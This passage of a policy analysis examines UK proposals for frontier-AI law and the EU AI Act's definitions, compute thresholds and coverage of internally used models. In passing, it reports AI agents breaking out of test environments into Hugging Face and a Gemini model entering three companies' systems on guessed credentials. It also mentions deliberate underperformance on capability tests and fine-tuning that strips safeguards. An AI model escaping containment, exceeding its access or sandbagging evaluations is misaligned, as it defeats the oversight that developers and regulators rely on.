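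Under Sobel's definition, the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a compromise in one or more relevant computer systems. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" must also have caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously. The definition depends on an event rather than on how capable a model is, so a small, old model could cause an emergency even though the most powerful one might never do so. Developers therefore do not have to rank their models against anyone else's.

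Data centres mostly run software for their customers. If a bank rents machines and runs a chatbot on them, it is unclear whether the data centre or only the bank has "used or deployed" the chatbot. "Contributed to" is also broad. An engineer might follow an AI assistant's bad advice on changing a network setting and bring the network down. The assistant would have contributed to the failure, although the engineer made the decision.

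A developer could not tell in advance whether its model would ever come under these powers, since that would depend on a future incident and on what a minister reasonably believed about it. This uncertainty matters less for an emergency power than for a duty to prepare safety documents every year, because nobody can list all emergencies beforehand and a company does not have to do anything until a minister uses the power. The company might still want to know what the minister could order, because a shutdown would affect every customer whose product depended on the model.

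### Banning superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to go much further. Its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, and create powers to monitor and control work that might lead to it. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A law on this subject has to identify its target by capability, because there is no established amount of compute at which a model becomes superintelligent.

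A definition based on human ability is more stable than one based on "today's most advanced models". Human ability changes very slowly, so a developer does not move in or out of the definition whenever a competitor releases a new model. But the comparison needs a list of tasks, a group of people to compare with and a rule for combining the results. The hard part is deciding how wide the range of tasks has to be, because a model might outperform every living mathematician and still be worse than a good site manager at running a building project. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that some general-purpose models already showed superhuman performance across a range of tasks, but nobody took this to mean that they were superintelligent.

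The ban's timing is a greater problem for developers than its wording. A company can test a finished model against a list of capabilities, but a ban on *development* applies during training, when the model's final capabilities can only be forecast. A developer therefore risks abandoning an expensive model that would have been lawful, or committing the offence by training for too long. The department had faced a milder form of this problem in 2024 and addressed it with forecasts based on compute and benchmarks. A ban could use the same proxies to set a lower threshold at which companies must notify an authority and submit to tests. Companies would then know when to report, although they still could not be sure where the prohibited capability began.

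ControlAI accepts considerable uncertainty because it regards the harm as catastrophic and irreversible. If that is right, forcing companies to stay well short of the boundary is part of the law's purpose, and a vague boundary deters some dangerous work that a precise one would permit. The argument is weaker if the definition also catches useful research that has no realistic path to superintelligence. A separate difficulty is that the draft aims to prevent development only within the United Kingdom. It would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but would do little about laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

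### Ten gaps and a duty to prevent harm

Byrne's committee took up the question of a wider law in October. Its inquiry opened with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and government officials. The committee promised to compare the evidence with the new protections proposed in the cyber bill.

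The inquiry's first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI had done valuable work, but only because developers cooperated. It had no guarantee that it would see a model before release, that it would hear about an incident, or that anyone would act if it thought a model unsafe and the developer disagreed.

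The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified, in the committee's order. For each gap, the right-hand column adds a question that Parliament would have to settle before developers could tell what closing the gap would require of them.

| Gap identified by the committee | Question a statute would have to settle |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | How severe and how likely must a harm be? |
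| No statutory powers for access to models | Which models, and how long before release? |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Who counts as independent? |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | When does an unfinished model come under the law? |
| No safety evidence required before release | Does a trial with a few customers count as release? |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Must companies report near misses? |
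| No powers to restrict or halt deployment | What evidence justifies an order to stop? |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Which open-weight models are dangerous enough? |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Does the developer or the company using the model pay? |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Are contractors protected, and for which disclosures? |

Some gaps would be easier to close than others. Parliament could protect employees who report serious dangers without deciding exactly which models are at the frontier, because protecting too many people does little harm. But a power to halt deployment can quickly destroy a product's value, so a company needs to know beforehand whether the power covers it and on what grounds the government can use it. The committee put the definition of harms and acceptable risks first, and closing several of the later gaps depends on it.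 An incident-reporting duty, for instance, requires some definition of which harms are serious enough to report.

The committee did not think any one kind of law would be enough, so it recommended combining targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how these would work together with existing law.

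The duty to prevent harm is the most open-ended of these. It is attractive because a developer would have to deal with a danger even if Parliament had not foreseen it. If an agent found a new way out of its test environment, the company could not defend itself by arguing that no rule mentioned that route. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had reached a similar view in September after considering different problems, including biased profiling of prisoners and sexualised deepfakes. The committee thought that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses using their models, and that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent the harm. Under that principle, the foreign developer in the story of Count Your Pennies Ltd might be held responsible.

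But a duty to "prevent harm" would leave a developer unsure what it had to do. Taken literally, the duty would make a company responsible for every fraud a criminal drafted with its chatbot. A workable version would presumably require reasonable steps against foreseeable harms, as British health and safety law requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), the government takes AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, but experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A developer could be confident that it had to do something about biological weapons, but much less sure about lost jobs or students who stop learning to write. A general duty can be drafted more tightly than this, but the committee's ten gaps show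 why it needs specific rules beside it. For example, a company cannot infer from a duty to prevent harm that it has to give AISI a model 30 days before release.

### Would a law cost Britain access to frontier models?

For a while the government seemed to be moving towards the committee's position. On 30 November Byrne asked Burnham about companies using AI to improve AI. Byrne (2026) records in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister quoted a letter he had just received, in which AISI warned that this was already accelerating development and that nobody knew how far it would go. Burnham called the moment "the start of a new conversation about AI". Byrne thought the principles Burnham set out that day owed much to the committee's report.

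Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law in a BBC interview. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated. He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, since much of the race was between the United States and China, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

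Reynolds was right that the developers are mostly elsewhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models and are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. But his claim about no country acting alone is too strong. South Korea has passed a framework act with a compute threshold, and the US state of California has a frontier law. Reynolds could more defensibly argue that Britain has less leverage than either the EU, which has a much larger market, or California, where several of the developers have their headquarters.

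There is a little evidence on how much access Britain would lose. Smith argues that regulation already slows British access, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU.

The figures support Reynolds less than they first appear to. Britain had no frontier law, so such a law cannot have caused the 7 percent of releases that were delayed or missing there. Privacy rules, online safety rules or ordinary commercial decisions may explain them. The EU has had binding duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, along with stricter competition rules for large technology companies, yet its figure is only 4 percentage points higher, and the AI Act may not account for all of that difference. The comparison has limits, however,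 because delays and outright refusals have very different consequences, and a single missing model could matter a great deal if British hospitals needed it to find security flaws in their software. A company may also accept rules in a market of 450 million people that it would not accept for Britain alone.

The threat to AISI's work is probably more serious than the threat to sales. Constantin cites a report that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Developers could stop showing AISI their unreleased models without losing revenue, whereas they would lose paying customers by leaving the British market. Early access is useful because AISI can find dangerous abilities in its tests. It recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, and the British government would want to know about such an ability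 before criminals could use it.

Yet this fear also shows how weak the present arrangement is. If developers can withdraw access because they dislike a bill, AISI depends on their goodwill just when the government most needs independent information. A statutory power over access would reduce that dependence, but only for companies that wanted to keep selling in Britain. The government could limit the risk of developers leaving by requiring only the testing that they already do voluntarily, which is roughly what Kyle proposed in 2024. A developer that already gives AISI early access would then have few new obligations to avoid by leaving.

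Byrne's answer works best for products. Foreign carmakers must meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain, and Parliament could similarly require companies that sell a chatbot or a paid connection to a model to provide safety evidence before the sale and report incidents afterwards. Conditions of sale do much less about open-weight models, which a British user can download from a foreign site without buying anything. They also do little about a model that a company is still training in the United States, so they would not have contained the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face from a test environment. Closing that gap would take cooperation from the American government or an international agreement.

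Burnham intends to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the committee has asked for evidence on using the presidency to secure a global convention. Reynolds's objection is a good reason to pursue a convention, but it also applies to the government's own amendment. Smith says the October clause would let ministers order foreign developers to test their models, and a company that would leave Britain over a testing duty might also leave over a power to impose one. However, a statute could specify in advance which models the company had to test, while under the clause it would have to wait for ministers to decide.

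## The EU AI Act: what counts as a general-purpose AI model

Unlike Britain, the European Union already has binding duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The AI Act's definition of such a model determines which companies have those duties. It also determines which companies can face the stricter duties for models with systemic risk, which normally begin above 10^25 FLOP. The definition is one long sentence with no number, so companies rely heavily on the Commission's guidelines, which give one. Since the summer of 2026, lawyers have been arguing about whether the definition covers models that no customer ever uses.

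### From regulating uses to regulating models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, put heavy duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most other software alone. It followed EU product safety law, which Kaminski (2026) identifies as the core of the Act's structure. Under that law, the maker of a lift states the lift's purpose, checks the lift against the requirements for that purpose, and then puts it on the market.

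A general-purpose model has no single purpose to check. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, and people soon used one model for essays, computer code and medical questions. Under the original scheme, a company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have had duties, but the company that trained it might have had none. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* describes how models such as GPT-4 made regulators rethink how they govern AI across this chain of companies. Negotiators reached a final agreement in December 2023, and the Act now has a separate chapter for providers of general-purpose models. Kaminski treats these provisions as a later addition that departs from the product safety framework.

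The new chapter departs only partly from product law. It still applies to a "provider" who places a model "on the market", and both terms come from that law. They suit a model sold to customers but fit badly when a developer keeps a model for its own use.

### Reading Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition includes models trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data, but models trained in other ways can also qualify. It covers models however they are placed on the market, but excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

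The Act gives no measure of "significant generality". The closest it comes is in its recitals, explanatory notes at the start of an EU law that help interpret the articles but cannot override them. Recital 98 suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The recital doesn't settle whether smaller models can qualify, and it gives no figure for "large".

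Whether a model performs a task "competently" depends on what it is compared with, and the Act doesn't specify a comparison. A model might draft a tenancy agreement better than most adults but worse than any housing lawyer. The judgment can also depend on which tools the developer gives the model during testing. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that a calculator or web search lets a model do work it could not do alone. In this study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, they suggest that policymakers decide which tools a model may use in assessments of its generality.

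Whether a model can perform a "wide range of distinct tasks" depends on how finely one divides up the work. A model that translates between any two of 200 languages can translate in 39,800 directions, which could count as one task or thousands. Burden and colleagues accept that the number of tasks needed for a wide range depends on how tasks are defined. If tasks are broad abilities such as logical reasoning, a handful may be enough, but if they are specific problem types, the number would need to be much higher.

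The last condition, integration into a variety of downstream products, excludes very little, because a developer can connect almost any capable model to other software. Burden and colleagues mention one possible exception, in which a developer uses cryptographic verification to make a model run only inside a particular device, such as a robot. That model could be highly capable and still fall outside the definition. The wording doesn't settle whether a contract forbidding other uses would have the same effect, although a contract is much easier to break or renegotiate.

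### The 10^23 test

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use an indicative criterion for general-purpose models, because the Commission decided that it could not list every ability such a model must have. A model should normally count if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. Computer code counts as text. The Commission put language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thought image and video models usually have a narrower range but are flexible enough to include.

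For this test, a developer counts only the computation that directly changes the model's parameters. The developer counts computation used to generate artificial training data later, when working out whether the model may have systemic risk.

The Commission meant 10^23 FLOP of training compute to correspond to the billion-parameter model in recital 98. It checked the figure against eight unnamed models of about that size, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its consultation draft, but raised it after excluding several small models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. This was sensible policy because it spared many small developers. But a university's model is no less general than a company's model of the same quality, so the change reflects whom the Commission wanted to regulate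 more than where generality begins.

The compute threshold also conflicts with the recital it is supposed to reflect. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts it below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A test based on parameters would probably have reversed both results.

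The guidelines include ten worked examples, summarised below.

| What the model does | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad internet data | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text but cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
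| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |

A transcription model that uses ten times the threshold amount of compute and generates text still isn't general-purpose if transcribing is the only thing it does well. This example is easy to classify because the model does only one task. If its developer added translation into forty languages, then summaries of meetings, then answers to questions about what people said, the model would become general-purpose at some point, but the Commission doesn't explain how to identify that point.

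The Commission describes models that meet the criterion without being general-purpose as exceptional, yet six of its ten examples are of this kind. Two of the six don't fit the criterion as written, which covers models that turn text into images, whereas a program that sharpens photographs starts from an image. A more serious problem is that the Commission gives no example of the opposite exception, a model below 10^23 FLOP that is general-purpose anyway. Halden, the invented Rotterdam company whose estimate is just below the threshold, needs guidance on that case.

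The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could classify the expanded transcription model either way. In May 2026 the Commission's web page for the guidelines still had the July 2025 text. In that text, the Commission says it may one day use benchmark tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

### Measuring generality directly

Burden and colleagues propose a way to do that. They start from 14 cognitive abilities that earlier researchers had drawn up from psychology and AI testing, and choose four as a minimum:

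- attention and search, such as finding the relevant clause in a long contract;
- comprehension and expression, which covers understanding and producing ideas in words or another form;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from a few examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They leave out abilities such as navigation and physical movement, which many useful models lack. They admit that a different set of four abilities could be defensible.

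Some tests are much harder than others, so an ordinary average of test scores would be misleading. Burden and colleagues therefore use ADeLe, a set of over 16,000 questions. Using written scoring rules, a language model has rated how much of each ability every question requires, and human reviewers have checked its ratings. A question about a long railway timetable, for example, might require a lot of search but almost no arithmetic.

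To measure a model's search ability at level 3, testers take the questions with a search demand of 3 and discard any that demand more than 3 of another ability, so that they don't mistake a failure caused by hard arithmetic for poor search. They then calculate how often the model answers the remaining questions correctly. Its score for the ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

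Burden and colleagues would eventually like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. The top levels would be difficult to calibrate. Researchers would need to test around 100,000 people to expect a single success at level 5, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions. They would also have to choose which population to test, since graduates and the general public would give different scales.

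In the final step, testers combine the scores for the four abilities to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. They can average the scores and set a minimum, or require a model to pass in, for example, three of the four abilities. Burden and colleagues tried several versions on 15 language models. The type of average made little difference because most models scored fairly evenly across the abilities, but the choice of minimum mattered a great deal. With a simple average, eight models pass at a minimum of 3.0, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The table shows six of the 15 models.

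| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 3.0? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

These results are a problem for the thresholds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ran ChatGPT in 2023 when lawmakers were writing the chapter on general-purpose models, fails at every level from 3.0 upwards. Burden and colleagues think a minimum of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations well, partly because it would include GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scores only 3.90 in their own table. The large LLaMA model also fails at 4.0. Meta reported training it on about 15 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. At that threshold, a model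 in the compute range where the EU presumes systemic risk would not count as general-purpose, and its provider would have neither set of duties.

A minimum of 2.0 would avoid these results, and the method allows it. Burden and colleagues tested the range from 3 to 4 to limit how many models would qualify, and they leave the legal threshold to the authorities. Their scores do reflect capability that a measure of compute would miss, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose developer trained it on the outputs of a stronger model, scores higher than a LLaMA model 29 times its size.

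The method follows the wording of the Act more closely than a compute count does, but it is less useful for planning ahead, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can run these tests only once the model exists. Testing also gives a developer whose model is near the threshold a reason to make it do badly on purpose, which is why Burden and colleagues want controlled test conditions. They designed the approach to stay relevant for about two years, so even a good version would need regular revision.

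### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that changes someone else's model may take on a provider's duties. The Act allows for this but doesn't say how large the change must be. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and again uses compute as an indicator. A downstream modifier normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

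Halden's model took 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A customer that retrained all 1 billion parameters would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of legal documents would use 6 × 10^17 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold and says that few modifications may currently reach it. It set the rule with future modifications in mind.

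The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would cover a company that lightly adapted a huge model but exclude one that completely reworked a small one.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of the relevant legal threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A modifier can therefore take on a provider's obligations because the original developer kept its compute figure secret. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. A modifier who knows this becomes a provider above 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but one who doesn't know becomes a provider at a sixtieth of that amount.

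Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk only has to document their own changes and deal with copyright in the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

The rule on modifications applies only to parties other than the model's original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the later training is extensive. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission suggests that control of the model's parameters may be important, which would point to the developer.

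Compute is a doubtful measure of how much a modification matters. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, as Sun and colleagues noted, while using far less than a third of the original compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) focuses on behaviour instead. Its direct approach is to test the original and modified models and compare either their ability scores or their answers to individual questions. If a company has only made a model run faster, its behaviour should be the same, so it need not count as a new model.

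Pacchiardi and colleagues' second approach uses facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning method and the amount of data and compute, to predict how much the model's behaviour will change. It is quicker and takes fewer resources. The Commission's one-third rule is a simple version of this approach, but the Commission justifies the figure by the effects it expects such modifications to have. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to test whether measures of this kind predict changes in behaviour.

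Suppose one customer strips the safeguards from Halden's model with a day of fine-tuning, while another spends 4 × 10^22 FLOP training it on more text of the same sort and gets slightly better answers. Under the Commission's indicator, only the second customer becomes a provider. Comparing the models' behaviour could reverse this, provided the tests included dangerous requests. That would be better for safety, but neither customer could be sure whether it was a provider until it had finished the work and run the tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model. They also set no threshold, and say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

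### Models that never leave the company

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only within the company. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to such models, and that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house.

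The contrary reading, that the Act does not cover unreleased models, starts with its article on scope. That article covers AI *systems* that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use, but it covers general-purpose *models* only when they are placed on the market. The difference looks deliberate. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, and recital 97 confirms that providers' duties begin once a model is on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, concludes that these provisions together leave a gap for unreleased models. On this view, the Act's drafters had finished products in mind, and a court should not fill the gap.

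Pistillo (2025) examined the question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, seven months before the Hugging Face incident. He first argues that "placing on the market" can cover more than selling. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment, and a company's own business is a commercial activity. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, because it is odd to speak of a company supplying a model to itself.

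His second reply is stronger. Developers usually build a model into an AI system, with tools, files and permissions, before their staff use it. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Commission's guidelines repeat this, and their examples of placing on the market include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

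Pistillo adds that under the contrary reading, the Act could perversely cover a modest internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on the company's most capable model, which is more likely to be dangerous.

His case is vulnerable because it depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to contradict them, so a company could argue that recital 97 adds something the drafters left out of the scope article. The recital also exempts purely internal processes that are inessential to serving customers and don't affect anyone's rights. Halden would be exempt on almost any reading if it used a model only to tidy up minutes of staff meetings, but probably not if it used the model to reject job applicants. A large developer whose unreleased model writes much of the code behind its chatbot would find it hard to argue that the model's work is inessential.

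The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, but it defines neither "scientific" nor "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows definitions from EU chemicals law, which treats controlled work on less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research and scaling up production as product research. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be exempt, but using a powerful model to build the next commercial one would not. EU data protection law, which he also cites, describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so developers would prefer that comparison.

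The Hugging Face incident is harder to bring under the Act than everyday internal use, because it happened in testing. The Act separately excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Pistillo accepts that this probably covers work done before staff start using a model. But the Act may still cover some models in testing. The Commission treats a provider's later versions as the same model, so an internal version that shares its first large training run with a product already on sale would seem to be part of that product's life cycle. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk would then apply while the internal version is being tested. This argument would not cover a model trained from scratch and never sold, and it might not cover one used only by staff in California, since the Act requires a connection to the EU.

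Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but may not require developers to report future ones. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed another such incident in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. The model had guessed credentials that it took to be part of the exercise.

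The Commission has started to use its powers before the question is settled. On 29 August 2026 it confirmed that its AI Office had sent formal requests for information to providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Huxiu puts the number at more than thirty and reports that the first request concerned systemic risk. According to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in their security tests. Since 2 August the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

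Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of enforcement, but it may not produce a ruling on whether the Act covers internal models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell other models in the EU, so they are already providers under the Act and can answer the Commission's questions without conceding that it covers unreleased ones. The Court of Justice would probably have to decide the question only if a company refused to answer because it considered an unreleased model not covered, or challenged a fine.

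## The EU AI Act: the line for models with systemic risk

Outside estimates put several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well above the AI Act's line of 10^25 FLOP, so these companies are clearly in the upper tier, which has stricter safety duties. Developers closer to the line find it harder to predict what the law will require of them. Negotiators chose the figure in late 2023, when very few models exceeded it, and by the summer of 2025 the Commission was considering a change.

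### Routes into the upper tier

Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it comes specifically from what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities" in general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products that use them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples, which Fortune (2026) quotes, include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

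A company cannot easily check a model against a definition like that. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model therefore belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models on benchmarks or other suitable tests. It is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

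Suppose Halden, the invented Rotterdam company, trains a model with 108 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the line. But the count is cumulative, so Halden must add the computation it used to generate artificial training data. If a 200-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion of those tokens for Halden, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the line.

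Halden then has to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after it knows that its model will pass the line. It may know this before training begins, because it decides on the number of parameters and tokens in advance.

When it notifies the Commission, Halden may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risk. Poor benchmark scores would be the obvious evidence, but a model still in training has no final scores, so a company that notifies early has to rely on forecasts. The presumption of systemic risk holds unless the Commission accepts the argument, so Halden would be wise to plan for the full set of duties even if it expects to win.

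A model below 10^25 can still end up in the upper tier. The Commission may designate it on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
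- the types of input and output;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and how readily it learns new tasks;
- reach among businesses, which counts as high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that the annex leaves unclear whether the Commission must apply all of these criteria or may choose among them, and how much weight each one has. A company can count its business customers but can't work out how the Commission would weigh a large number of them against a mediocre benchmark score. Designation requires a decision, so the company at least hears about it, and after six months it can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. However, on the wording of Article 51, a model that matches the best models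 has high-impact capabilities even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and its provider would have to notify the Commission without waiting for a designation.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the extra duties in its advice to providers. They must evaluate the model, which includes deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

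### How the number aged

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI later estimated its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold that EU negotiators chose in December 2023. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold.

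| Date | Models at 10^25 FLOP or more | What Epoch AI counted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | GPT-4, on its release |
| March 2024 | A few, with no exact figure | Models whose compute it could estimate at the time |
| June 2025 | 33 | Publicly disclosed models, leaving out fine-tuned variants |

The entry for 2024 comes from *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which warned that thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the frontier. At least nine of the 33 models on the 2025 list had already come out by the end of March 2024, including Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, but Rahman and colleagues had no compute estimates for some of these when they wrote.

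Even the figure of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and it took only one, for Inflection-2, directly from a developer's announcement. Where developers published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Qwen model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU's line.

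A count under the Act would differ from 33 anyway. Two of the models, both from Inflection, are at exactly 1.0 × 10^25, and the presumption applies only above that. OpenAI probably built its o1 model on GPT-4o or something similar, and the Commission might count two entries as one because it treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's life. The count could also be higher, because Epoch AI left out 22 models that it thought were below the line but couldn't be confident about.

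Second-hand reports from spring 2026 give two hard-to-reconcile counts of models above the threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributes a count of 12 "notable" models to an Epoch report from April. By 2 May, Tech Jacks Solutions put the count at more than 30, and suggested that developers had released many models in twelve days or that Epoch had revised its method.

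A mix-up is more likely. "More than 30" fits the list of publicly disclosed models from June 2025, and 12 is the number of developers on that list, so somebody may have confused developers with models. The word "notable" doesn't explain the 12, because Epoch AI treats any model that cost over a million dollars to develop as notable, and training at this scale costs far more. Tech Jacks Solutions also puts recent compute growth at about 44-fold a year, which looks like a misplaced decimal point because it is ten times Epoch's own long-run figure. Neither "more than 30" nor 12 is a safe guide to how many models the presumption covered in 2026.

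The total has almost certainly risen since June 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the Commission does not raise the threshold, most of these models will be well behind the best of their day, and their providers will have good grounds for rebuttal. The AI Office would then spend much of its time deciding which models to exempt from the upper tier.

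### Which way should the line move?

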